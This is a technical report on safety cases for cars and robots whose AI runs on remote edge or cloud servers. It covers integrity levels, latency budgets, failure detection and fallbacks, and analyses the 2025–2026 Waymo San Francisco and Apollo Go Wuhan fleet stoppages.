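# Safety assurance for vehicles and plants that depend on AI running in a remote network

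## What a safety case must show when the AI runs elsewhere

Safety assurance is the work of showing that a machine is acceptably safe for its job. Engineers long did this for machines whose computers were on board or in a nearby cabinet. Some cars, robots and industrial machines now offload part of their computing, which means they send it over a network to be done elsewhere. A delivery robot may stream camera images to a server that recognises the objects in them, or a car may query a large model in a data centre about how to pass a blocked lane. The machine's behaviour then depends on radio links, servers and software that its maker may not own. The evidence for its safety must either cover these or show that the machine stays safe without them.

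A vehicle or plant can have its computing done in three places. On-board computers keep working when the network fails. An edge server is nearby, for instance at a mobile operator's base station or on the factory site. A cloud data centre may be hundreds of kilometres away and serve many customers at once.

The remote part can be a learned component (software whose behaviour comes from training on data), conventional software whose rules programmers wrote and reviewers can read, or a person at a screen. A broken radio link cuts off all three, but showing that their answers are right requires a different kind of evidence for each.

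### Why the computing moves out

Cost is the most obvious reason to run the AI remotely. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (Parsa, Han and Choi, 2026) models the economics for New York City. It estimates that a compact driving model needs about 85 trillion simple operations a second (85 TOPS) of on-board computing, with hardware costing $400 per vehicle per year. A vision-language-action model, which reasons over camera images before it outputs a path, needs about 3,000 TOPS, and its hardware costs up to $8,500 per vehicle per year. A private car is parked for about 95% of the day, so this hardware would sit idle most of the time, whereas a shared pool of processors could serve whichever cars are on the road. The operator can also update one pool more easily than a whole fleet.

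Energy matters too for battery-powered machines. *Radio-Coverage-Aware Path Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) covers drones and ground robots that send heavy vision tasks to nearby computers or data centres so that they can operate longer. A server can also use data that the machine lacks. Cameras fixed above a junction or garage ramp can cover areas hidden from a vehicle, and *eCAV* (2025), a platform for testing connected cars, supports edge algorithms that share information from beyond one vehicle's line of sight.

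The car can run part of the large driving model itself, and Parsa and colleagues compare three places to split it. If the car sends compressed sensor data, it needs an uplink of about 100 megabits a second and only 5 TOPS of on-board computing. If it runs the first vision stages and sends their output, the uplink falls to 25 megabits a second and the on-board load rises to 550 TOPS. If it sends only a compact summary of the scene, the uplink falls to 3 megabits a second, but the on-board load rises to 2,900 TOPS, nearly all of the model's computing.

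The option that saves the most hardware therefore leaves the car with enough computing to compress video but not to drive itself to the kerb when the link drops. For safety, the car needs the compact model back as a backup. This would cost roughly $400 a year on the same price list, about a twentieth of the price of the large model's hardware, so the option would still save money.

### Hazards, safety functions and integrity levels

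A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as a robot arm moving while somebody stands within its reach. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes its parts as claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. The writer splits a broad claim, such as "this vehicle is safe enough to operate here", into narrower ones until a test, an analysis or an inspection directly supports each one. The argument is usually inductive, meaning that good evidence makes the conclusion likely but does not prove it.

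Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly or failing in a safe way. The IEC (2004), the international standards body for electrical technology, illustrates it in a guide to its standard IEC 61508 with a machine whose rotating blade sits under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis shows that the blade could injure a cleaner, so the machine needs a safety function. When someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, the machine must cut power to the motor and brake the blade to a stop within one second. A risk assessment then determines how reliable this function must be, based on how badly a cleaner could be hurt and how often anyone lifts the cover.

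The answer to that second question is a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4. The blade's function gets SIL 2. For functions that work continuously, each grade corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) gives these ranges for railways. The last column converts each range into running time for a single machine that never switches off.

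| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

These spans are much shorter across a fleet. A thousand machines running day and night at the weak end of SIL 3 would together produce a dangerous failure about every 14 months. Car makers use a similar scale for road vehicles, ASIL A to D, and assign levels based on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it.

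In the IEC's guide, the safety-related system includes everything from the sensor through the control logic and communication systems to the actuator, as well as any critical action by a human operator. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, adds utilities. If a safety function needs a power supply, the power supply is also safety-related and needs matching integrity. Under these rules, if the blade's stop command came from a cloud server, the server, its cooling, the fibre and the radio would all belong to the safety function.

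When one system carries out several safety functions, the IEC applies the strictest safety level among them to the whole system, unless the functions are sufficiently independent of each other. Designers therefore have a strong reason to keep the function with the strictest level small and separate.

Learned components sit uneasily with hourly limits. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train maker Alstom, note that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy, and that railways do not currently use AI in safety-critical functions. Accuracy counts errors per answer, though, and a SIL counts dangerous failures per hour, so comparing them takes a conversion. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) gives one for a camera system that predicts where a person near a robot will be:

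dangerous failures per hour = decisions per hour × chance that a decision is wrong × chance that a wrong decision ends in harm

A machine that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. At 99% accuracy, 360 of them are wrong. To meet even the least strict end of SIL 3, no more than about 1 in 3.6 billion of those errors may end in harm. Luck can't plausibly make harm that rare, so other safeguards must. This calculation is also too simple, because errors cluster. Consecutive camera frames look alike, so a model that misses a person in one frame will probably miss them in the next. The paper corrects for this by counting its test data as a smaller number of effectively independent samples, which widens the uncertainty around the error rate. Clustering probably also raises the danger, since a robot can tolerate one bad frame far more easily than two seconds of them.

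Hardware wears out at random, and engineers can measure how often. Conventional software fails because somebody specified or wrote it wrongly, and the same input triggers the same failure every time. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that developers therefore meet the higher SILs for software by using more rigorous development techniques, without measuring a failure rate. A learned component has no written rules to which they can apply that rigor, and standards committees are still working out substitutes.

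*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, summarises expert discussions held in 2024. The experts concluded that safety is a property of the whole system, so a "safety metric" for a learned component is a contradiction in terms. Engineers can measure how well the component performs, but whether the machine is safe depends on what surrounds the component.

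### The time budget

Second, a safety case must account for response time, which runs from an event in the world to the machine's reaction. A correct answer is useless if it arrives after the collision. Parsa and colleagues divide response time into nine steps, which this report puts into six groups. The figures come from their analytical model and its assumptions, not from measurements on a moving car. The part that runs remotely is a learned driving model.

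| Stage | What happens | Modelled time |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Cameras and laser scanners capture the scene; the car then prepares the data | 5 ms, plus 5 to 12 ms if it runs part of the model itself |
| Uplink | The car waits for a radio slot, transmits, and the data cross the fibre to the server | under 1 ms to more than 60 ms |
| Queueing | The request waits for a free processor | near 0 to 5 ms |
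| Inference | The model computes its answer | about 1 ms (compact model) to 145 ms (vision-language-action model) |
| Downlink | The answer travels back | 1 to 2 ms |
| Actuation | The car checks the answer and issues commands | 3 ms |

The study sets two time budgets for remote AI. A car that plans ten times a second has 100 milliseconds to receive an answer that steers it directly. Advice that only refines the plan can take 300 milliseconds, provided an on-board controller can act within 100. The study evaluated the vision-language-action model in 432 combinations of network generation, split, fleet size and usage. In 2026, none met the 100-millisecond budget and 293 met the 300-millisecond one, some of them by assuming 6G performance targets. The obstacle at 100 milliseconds is mostly the model, which rereads its weights from memory for every piece of output, and a faster network would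 not shorten that step. A more compact number format would roughly halve the reading time, so the result applies to one way of building the model and may not last.

Safety depends much less on the average delay than on tail latency, the delay of the slowest responses, for example the slowest 1 in 100. A machine that sends ten requests a second gets one of these slow responses every ten seconds on average. In the New York model, tail latency stays flat as cars join a radio cell, then climbs steeply as the cell fills, because cars share the uplink and interfere with each other's signals.

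Parsa and colleagues require that no more than 1 response in 100,000 miss its deadline. At 36,000 requests an hour, that still allows each car about one late answer every three hours, millions of times more often than SIL 3 allows a dangerous failure. Nearly every late answer must therefore be harmless, and only something on board can ensure that. Their calculation also treats the delays at each step as independent. That may be reasonable on an ordinary day, but in a regional power cut or a crowded stadium, the radio queue, the fibre and the servers could all slow down together, and long delays would be more common than the model predicts.

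Delay increases the distance a vehicle travels before it responds to a hazard. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) simulated a car whose trajectory planner, one module of a larger driving system, ran either on board or on an edge server. In 99 of 100 runs, the car reacted to a sudden obstacle within 0.319 seconds with the planner on board and within 0.450 seconds with it offloaded. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels another 1.8 metres in the extra time.

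Fault handling has its own time limit, because the machine must notice the fault, switch to its fallback and reach a safe condition before an accident happens. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour might declare the link dead after 300 milliseconds of silence, need 100 milliseconds to hand over to its on-board software, and brake at 5 metres per second squared. It would travel 4.2 metres before noticing the fault, 1.4 during the handover and 19.3 while braking, nearly 25 metres in all. If the car can see only 20 metres of clear road, the fallback acts too late. Designers can fix this by shortening the timeout, keeping the fallback software running so that it takes over faster, or making the car drive slower whenever it depends on the link.

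### Late, missing and wrong answers

A remote service can respond late, not respond at all, or respond on time with a wrong answer, and these failures need different defences.

Missing answers are the easiest to catch. The machine runs a timer, called a watchdog, and falls back when it expires. Late answers are harder to catch, because a delayed message may look valid while describing a scene that has changed. Industrial engineers deal with both through the black channel, a communication link that they assume to be unreliable. They place every safety check at its two ends, so the link itself does not have to be certified. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, use a black channel over factory Wi-Fi to carry stop commands from a conventional safety controller to a robot. Sequence numbers let the receiver detect lost or repeated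 messages, a checksum exposes corrupted data, and a watchdog brings the robot to a standstill if messages stop coming.

The timer setting is a compromise. A short timeout catches trouble early, but it also stops the machine for every brief network fault, which engineers call a spurious trip. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on occupational safety, noted in 1998 that greater safety often means a higher rate of such trips. Spurious trips reduce output on a production line and may themselves be a hazard on a public road.

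These checks do not catch wrong answers from the server. If the server misreads the scene and sends a path through a pedestrian, the message still arrives on time with the right sequence number and an intact checksum. The black channel guarantees only that the machine received what the server sent. The model may be wrong because the scene is unfamiliar, an operator loaded a faulty update, or an attacker altered the data. *Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services* (2026), from the same Ulm University group as the trajectory-planner simulation, treats both the wireless link and the edge server as sources of danger and concludes that a vehicle which offloads functions needs a local safety component.

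### How much the machine depends on the answer

The same remote model can be a minor convenience or a single point of failure, depending on what the machine does with its output.

At the lowest degree, the service only gives advice, which the machine or a person beside it can ignore and carry on without. An advisory service can still be safety-related, because bad advice can hurt people. The IEC's own examples of safety-related systems include a decision-support tool whose erroneous results affect safety. If a worker in practice always follows the service's suggestions, they have the same effect as commands. Designers should also not expect too much of a worker who is there to catch mistakes. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action 1 time in 10, and accepts no figure lower than 1 in 100, even after exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

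With a local checker, the remote output controls the machine, but a simple on-board function tests each output and can reject it. A checker might refuse any path that crosses an obstacle seen by the car's own sensors, or any speed above a fixed limit. The safety case can then rely on the checker even if the remote model is large, learned and impossible to verify, provided the checker is small enough to verify and independent enough to fail separately. Participants in the 2024 seminar thought that formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically, were unlikely ever to work for neural networks but were well suited to such monitors and safety wrappers.

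A checker can reject only what it can test, however, so its usefulness depends on why the computing was offloaded. If the designer did it to save money or energy, the car's own sensors still see the scene, and the checker can compare the remote path with what they see. If the purpose was to see around a corner, the checker has no onboard data to confirm that the hidden side street is empty. At best, it can limit the car to a speed from which it could stop within the road its own sensors see, which loses much of the benefit of the wider view.

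Under sole control, the machine follows the remote service's commands with no independent check on board. HSE's rule then requires every element in the chain, including the model, to meet the integrity level of the function. For a learned component, the safety case must support figures like those in the SIL table with evidence that hardly anyone currently knows how to produce.

### The argument in five claims

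A convincing safety case for a machine with remote AI can be laid out as five claims. Each needs its own evidence, and strong evidence for one does not make up for weak evidence for another.

1. **The system is safe while the service works.** With the link up and the answers on time, the machine must still be acceptably safe in the environment that the case describes. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report what six British regulatory and assurance bodies wanted to see at a workshop on inspection robots, and one request was that a case spell out its assumptions about the system and its surroundings. For a remote service these would include radio coverage, the number of machines per cell and the exact version of the model. The last is slippery. Easy updates were one of the attractions of the cloud, and each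 update can undercut the test evidence for every machine on the same night. Wagner and Carlan want the case revised after every safety-relevant change, and they attach to its claims indicators, such as rates of perception failure, that warn when a claim may have become false.

2. **The machine detects failures in time.** This covers late, missing and wrong answers, and "in time" means within the distance or seconds that the hazard leaves. Timers and sequence numbers can support the claim for late and missing answers. For wrong ones it rests on the local checker and on an honest account of what the checker cannot see.

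3. **The fallback is safe.** A machine that has lost its service enters a degraded mode, a reduced way of operating such as crawling along on simpler on-board software. An automated vehicle that cannot continue at all must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. Engineers like stopping because for most machines it takes no intelligence: cut the power and the motion ends. Ding and colleagues show where this breaks down. A walking humanoid robot falls over when it loses power, so its safe state is standing still in balance, and that takes a working controller. A drone has the same problem in a worse place. The regulators at the British workshop wanted cases to cover fallback modes as well as normal ones, and evidence that the safety system is independent of the AI it guards.

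4. **The fallback still works if every machine needs it at once.** If two units each fail 1 time in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, both fail together 1 time in a million. A common-cause failure, one fault that disables several units or safeguards at the same time, ruins this arithmetic; the ILO Encyclopaedia's examples are a shared power supply and a specification error copied into both units. A remote service is a shared supply by design. On-board fallbacks can survive its loss, but some fallbacks draw on shared resources themselves. A backup radio cell that is comfortable with its own traffic may choke when a neighbour's cars all switch to it. Ten remote operators who can help one stranded car a minute cannot help two hundred, and a stop at the roadside assumes free roadside. Robotaxi fleets have already come to a halt in Wuhan and San Francisco, so the case has to consider the whole fleet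 failing on one afternoon, and a test of one vehicle with its antenna unplugged cannot settle that.

5. **Each duty has an owner.** The machine's maker, the network operator, the data-centre company, the developer of the model and the operator of the site may be five separate firms. Somebody has to set the timeout, and doing it well takes the network operator's knowledge of delays together with the maker's knowledge of braking distances. Somebody has to tell the maker before the model changes, and somebody needs the authority to keep the machines parked until the evidence has caught up. The British workshop raised accountability, and who is liable when an autonomous system fails, among the open problems. A duty that falls between two contracts leaves a gap in the other four claims as well, because their evidence goes stale when nobody has the job of renewing it.

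## Robotaxi fleets that stopped: Wuhan and San Francisco

Two robotaxi fleets have already had many cars need their fallback at the same time. This happened to Waymo in San Francisco during a blackout in December 2025, and to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, in Wuhan in March 2026. Both fleets use on-board AI to detect the road, plan a path and steer, with support from remote services. The incidents show how much trouble even partial dependence on a remote network can cause, but they did not test cars whose driving model runs in a data centre. Such cars would have had less to fall back on.

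The remote component was a person in San Francisco and a cloud platform in Wuhan. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium that publishes best practices for automated vehicles, defines remote assistance as guidance or suggestions that a human gives a vehicle from elsewhere, without controlling it directly. A car can request this help in situations it was not designed to handle. Press accounts do not describe the Wuhan platform further or suggest that it ran a learned driving model.

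### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan began calling the traffic police about driverless cars that had stopped in the middle of the road. The cars were on the second and third ring roads and other main routes, some of them on elevated sections, and traffic backed up behind them. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a retrospective published 100 days later by the Chinese news site iFeng, gives about 80 to 100 cars. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu gives at least 100, and *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, by the South Korean reporter 김 (2026), gives dozens. The difference hardly matters for safety, because even the lowest count means that dozens of cars had the same trouble on the same evening.

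iFeng reports that passengers sat in stopped cars on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and that neither the SOS button nor the phone in the back-seat screen brought effective help, so the traffic police had to get them out. In iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a passenger says he pressed the emergency button several times and the system hung up each time. He reached customer service only after more than 20 calls, and the rescue staff were still slow to come. iFeng also reports several rear-end collisions, in which drivers could not avoid the stationary cars in time.

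Baidu suspended the service across Wuhan on 1 April, and on 9 July most of the cars were still under covers in out-of-the-way car parks. The consequences reached beyond the city. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported on 23 July that China was authorising robotaxis again after a suspension of several months. On 3 August iFeng relayed a report that passengers could again hail Apollo Go cars in Wuhan's economic development zone, Caidian and Hanyang. The date of the return is uncertain, because 김 had written in mid-July that Baidu was already resuming in stages.

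### Confirmed facts and press accounts

The police provisionally concluded that a system fault had stopped the cars, and they reported no injuries. The rear-end collisions may still have happened without injuring anyone, but the evidence for them comes from press reports. The only confirmation from Baidu in those reports came from customer service staff, who said the company had suspended the service.

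The detailed explanation comes from the press. iFeng reported, without naming a source, that the cars lost communication with the cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy that stopped them where they were. Its August report instead describes a fault in the cloud system itself. A second mobile network in each car might have prevented the stop if the radio link failed, but not if the platform failed.

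Either version would fit the police finding. In both, the software detected that something was missing and carried out its fallback as designed. A test engineer who checked one car on a quiet road would probably have passed it. The weakness was that the fallback left the car stationary in a live traffic lane, and an ordinary failure was enough to expose it.

### China's rule for a lost connection

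Chinese regulators were already drafting a mandatory standard when the cars stopped. *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a 62-page proposal whose comment period closed on 13 April, two weeks after the Wuhan incident. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a near-final version, the approval draft, on 16 June. The official standard is GB 44721-2026, *Intelligent and connected vehicle—Safety requirements for automated driving system*, and the reference list *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) dates its issue to 30 July 2026. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported on 1 September that the final text was public and covers remote assistance.

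The mandatory standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary one from 2024. Nobody may make, sell or import a product in China that fails to comply with a mandatory national standard. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems and excludes automated parking. A Level 3 system drives by itself under stated conditions but needs a person ready to take over. A Level 4 system, the kind robotaxis use, needs nobody in the driving seat. SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026) and Internet Info Agency (2026) both report that the approval draft gave models already on the market 13 more months to comply. That transition would end on 1 August 2028.

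The provision that matters most for Wuhan covers the loss of outside help. iFeng reports that, under the approval draft, a system must carry out a reasonable control strategy using its local system alone if communication becomes unstable or remote assistance fails. Internet Info Agency adds that a Level 4 system must manage risk by itself and may not rely on remote assistance for the driving task. Sidley, which read the earlier draft in an AI-generated translation, found that it allowed remote assistance in situations the system cannot handle, such as collisions, malfunctions and passengers' requests, and required the maker to monitor the communication link. These accounts describe drafts, and the issued clause may be worded differently.

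This rule's plain words would not have required the Wuhan cars to keep moving. According to iFeng, the cars did use their local systems, which carried out a strategy of stopping. Whether that would comply depends on whether an inspector would call the strategy "reasonable". Sidley complains that the earlier draft uses words such as "appropriate", "reasonable" and "sufficient" without defining them, and that it sets far more detailed requirements for Level 3 than for Level 4. Because China approves vehicle models before sale, whereas American makers certify their own, the vague wording leaves a good deal to the approving authority.

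Two other passages suggest a stricter answer. The earlier draft required that a car whose user fails to take over be able to change lanes and reach a place where it can stop without obstructing traffic. Sidley describes that clause as covering a user who cannot take over, so it may not apply to a robotaxi that has no such user. The general benchmark does apply to robotaxis. According to MIIT's summary in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. A human driver whose phone loses its signal on a ring road keeps driving, so by that standard it is hard to defend a car that stops in the lane because it has lost its signal, at least while its own sensors and computers still work.

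The inspection scheme combines a review of the maker's safety management and safety case with confirmation tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation. Tests of single cars cannot show how a hundred of them would affect traffic on a ring road, so evidence about the fleet has to come from the safety case or simulated traffic.

Some Chinese cities regulate the assistance given to driverless cars as well as the cars themselves. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require a minimal-risk response and the dispatch of staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. The default is one remote safety officer per car, but with approval one officer may cover up to three. The 15-minute limit is written for a single car, so if a hundred cars were stranded at once, the operator would need close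 to a hundred crews on call, unless several cars happened to be standing together.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then proceeds in turn. The cars did not need a server to do this, but in some cases the on-board software requested human confirmation that going ahead was the safest choice.

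Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also describes a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which produced a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

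The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, gives a harsher account in its report of a city hearing on 2 March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders moved at least two themselves. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

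Neither side's headline figure shows how well the cars coped. Waymo counted successful crossings and gave no number for failures. The authority counted stalled cars, and its total may treat a car that paused for 90 seconds the same as one that blocked a junction for an hour. The two figures imply about one stalled car for every five successful crossings, though some cars may have stalled more than once and others may have been stuck behind them. A better assessment would require knowing how long the disabled cars obstructed traffic, which Waymo's representatives declined to tell the hearing. They also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars and the date by which the company would have more capacity.

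Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. The cars needed a working link to receive that command, and at least much of the San Francisco fleet still had one that evening. iFeng reported that Wuhan's cars had lost theirs, in which case an operator there could not have parked and recalled them the same way.

The company apologised at the hearing and said the surge in assistance requests had slowed both its remote staff and its hotline for first responders. City officials called the response times unacceptable and cited one case that took almost an hour. Both sides agreed that the city's emergency crews were moving too many disabled robotaxis and that this was not their job.

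Since the blackout, Waymo has changed its software to give the whole fleet information about regional outages, so that cars hesitate less often at dark junctions. It told the hearing that it had increased training for hotline dispatchers and set up a system for prioritizing operational problems. It also promised better emergency protocols, and it had already trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars.

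### Smith's objections and Waymo's answer

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith thinks the trouble starts with SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the numbered levels of automation, because it sets no minimum for what counts as a "minimal risk condition". He has argued for four years that it should. In his view, a car is Level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for an answer or reaches a proper minimal risk condition. If it would "simply pause in an active lane of traffic" where a human driver would not, he considers Level 3 arguably the better label.

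That distinction matters commercially as well as formally, because a Level 3 car needs a person ready to take over, and a robotaxi has no such person on board. According to the transportation authority, many of the cars did pause in travel lanes.

Before Waymo explained what had happened, Smith offered three guesses about the cause. The blackout might have taken down the wireless links, so that no help could reach the cars. The links might have worked, but the cars' own software might have rejected the assistants' recommendations. Or Waymo might have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests once there were more than it could answer. The backlog described in Waymo's statement of 23 December, which Smith added to his piece as an update, fits the third guess best, and so does the triage scheme that Waymo set up afterwards. The backlog does not rule out the second guess, since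 requests also take longer to handle when a car keeps rejecting an assistant's suggestions.

He also noticed in the pictures that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. An assistant who handles requests in the order they arrive may work on a car that cannot move until the one in front has gone. Freeing the front car first could release several at once, but only a system that treats the cars as a group can identify which car that is.

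Waymo names the scale of the blackout and the number of dead signals as the main causes of the gridlock, and says its own delays added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. This is fair, since the city had told residents to stay at home, but it explains only why the requests piled up. Waymo does not address what the cars should do while they wait, which was Smith's original point. Smith also wants Waymo to be "much more forthcoming" about what went wrong, including what it does not yet know. Waymo's refusals at the hearing ten weeks later did not help its case.

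### How a queue gets out of hand

A backlog like Waymo's can form quickly, as this example shows. Its numbers are invented because the company has not published its own. Suppose 20 agents answer requests that take 30 seconds each, so the team clears 40 a minute. As long as fewer than 40 arrive each minute, the cars hardly wait. If a blackout raises the rate to 60 a minute, the line grows by 20 cars every minute, and after half an hour 600 cars are waiting. A car that joins the line at that point waits 15 minutes, because the team still clears only 40 requests a minute.

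Delays also continue after the surge ends. If the rate then falls to 20 requests a minute, the queue shrinks by 20 cars a minute and takes another half hour to clear, so a 30-minute surge causes an hour of delays.

The queue grew because requests arrived close together and a team sized for an ordinary day has little spare capacity. The total work was small enough that, even if all of San Francisco's 7,000 successful crossings had required a 30-second check, these 20 agents could have handled them in just under three hours. The table shows the queue after half an hour under small changes to the same example.

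| Change | Requests per minute | Answers per minute | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Delay for the next car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| A quarter more agents | 60 | 50 | 300 | 6 minutes |
| A quarter fewer requests | 45 | 40 | 150 | just under 4 minutes |
| Both | 45 | 50 | no lasting queue | short |

Cutting requests shortens the queue more than increasing staff by the same proportion, which supports Waymo's decision to give the cars information about the outage. This does not settle whether the new software should cross with fewer checks. A confirmation request is a safety measure, so an operator who removes it to shorten the queue has to show that the car's unassisted choice at a dark junction is good enough.

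Triage doesn't shorten the queue, but it changes which cars wait longest. Suppose one request in 20 comes from a car blocking an ambulance or a fire station. That is 3 of the 60 requests each minute, and a team that takes them first answers them almost at once, while the other cars wait a little longer. Recognising those cars is hard, because a request might look like any other until somebody opens the video.

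Real queues are worse than the example because stuck cars hold up other cars, which then send requests of their own. If each waiting car caused one further request every half hour, the 600 cars in the line would add 20 requests a minute, doubling the backlog's original growth rate. Smith warns of this kind of spiral when an operator manages its requests badly. Difficult situations also take longer than 30 seconds to resolve, and a blackout produces more of them.

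An operator can also break the spiral by reducing demand. If the operator in the example stopped taking new trips once 100 cars were waiting, it would do so after five minutes, when the delay was still two and a half minutes. Waymo paused its service only as the outage persisted and the city urged people off the streets. Alternatively, an operator could staff for the worst case. At Shanghai's loosest ratio, one officer for three cars, a fleet of 1,500 cars would have 500 officers. If every car called at the same moment, the last would get an answer after a minute and a half. But the operator would then pay for a third of a driver per car, which weakens the case for a driverless taxi.

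The same arithmetic applies to shared inference servers, but the queue grows much faster. Twenty processors that each need 50 milliseconds per answer can give 400 answers a second, enough for 40 cars that each send ten requests a second. If 60 cars connect, 600 requests arrive each second and the queue grows by 200 a second. After a fifth of a second, 40 requests are waiting and a new one waits 100 milliseconds, which uses up the whole planning budget that Parsa and colleagues set for remote driving. Human agents would have had minutes to notice the trouble, but nobody can react this quickly, so the limit on connected cars must be in place beforehand.

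Unlike human agents, a server can discard an old request when a newer camera frame arrives from the same car. The delay then stays short, but each car gets fewer answers, between six and seven a second in this example. Alternatively, the server can refuse 20 of the 60 cars and serve the rest properly. The refused cars can then switch to their fallback at once, which may be safer than serving all 60 slightly too slowly. Either policy belongs in the safety case, because it determines which cars lose remote support and when.

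### One fault, every car

Staffing plans usually assume that cars need help independently of one another. Suppose that is true and each of 1,500 cars needs help for one minute in every thousand. On average, one or two cars need help at any moment, and the chance that more than ten do is below one in a million, so a dozen agents would seem more than enough. A blackout breaks the assumption because every car in the district faces dark traffic signals at once.

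In San Francisco, remote help was still available, but a common cause pushed demand for it above capacity. In Wuhan, if the press accounts are right, remote help became unavailable while demand was ordinary. Extra agents would not have helped in Wuhan, nor would a more reliable cloud platform have helped in San Francisco.

An earthquake or a flood could knock out traffic signals and phone masts at the same time. Smith said the blackout might have cut the wireless links, and that he did not know whether Waymo's cars could use several mobile networks or an alternative to them. He and the law scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, and a public that has come to rely on the cars. A federal advisory committee, since disbanded, made a similar recommendation in late 2024.

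The same fault can also disrupt the services meant to deal with its effects. Passengers in Wuhan could not get through on the emergency button or the phone line, either because the calls ran through the failed system or because too many people were calling too few staff. Waymo's hotline for first responders slowed down in the same surge as its remote assistance, which suggests that they shared staff or software. A fire crew blocked by a robotaxi needs an answer most urgently when everyone else is calling too. A hotline with its own staff and phone connection would cost little compared with a fleet.

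Duplicate systems can still fail together. Two mobile networks may share a mast or its electricity supply, and two cloud regions may receive the same faulty update within the hour. An operator can limit the risk from faulty updates by updating a few cars or one region first and waiting before updating the rest, although this means running mixed versions for a while. To limit the risk from shared infrastructure, it needs information from the network companies about what they share. A safety case should include evidence that two suppliers are independent, rather than assume it because there are two of them.

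### When a stop in the lane is not a safe state

If a car has lost its main sensors or its brakes are failing, stopping early is probably the best thing it can do, even in the lane, because a stationary car cannot run anyone over. But stopping shifts the danger to the people behind, who must notice the car and brake.

That danger depends mostly on traffic speed and how far ahead drivers can see. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 40 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour and 83 metres from 80. If a bend or a lorry hides the stationary robotaxi until it is 60 metres away, the driver at 50 stops about 20 metres short of it, while the driver at 80 hits it at about 54 kilometres an hour. The same fallback can therefore be acceptable on a slow city street and dangerous at night on an elevated ring road, which has fast traffic and may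 have no hard shoulder.

The number of stopped cars also matters. One stationary car on a wide street is a nuisance, but other drivers can pass it. As 김 reports, Chinese commentators concluded that a safe stop may be right for one car but create a new hazard for the city's traffic when dozens stop together. An analysis limited to the car, its passengers and the vehicles around it would also miss harm to a patient in an ambulance three streets away. San Francisco's 40-minute delay shows that this harm belongs on the hazard list.

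The choice of fallback should therefore depend on what the car has lost. A robotaxi that has only lost its connection can still detect its surroundings and steer, so it could drive at reduced speed to the next exit, side street or parking bay and stop there without waiting for permission. At 40 kilometres an hour, it would reach a ring-road exit 2 kilometres ahead in three minutes, whereas some passengers in Wuhan sat in cars stopped in the lane for nearly two hours.

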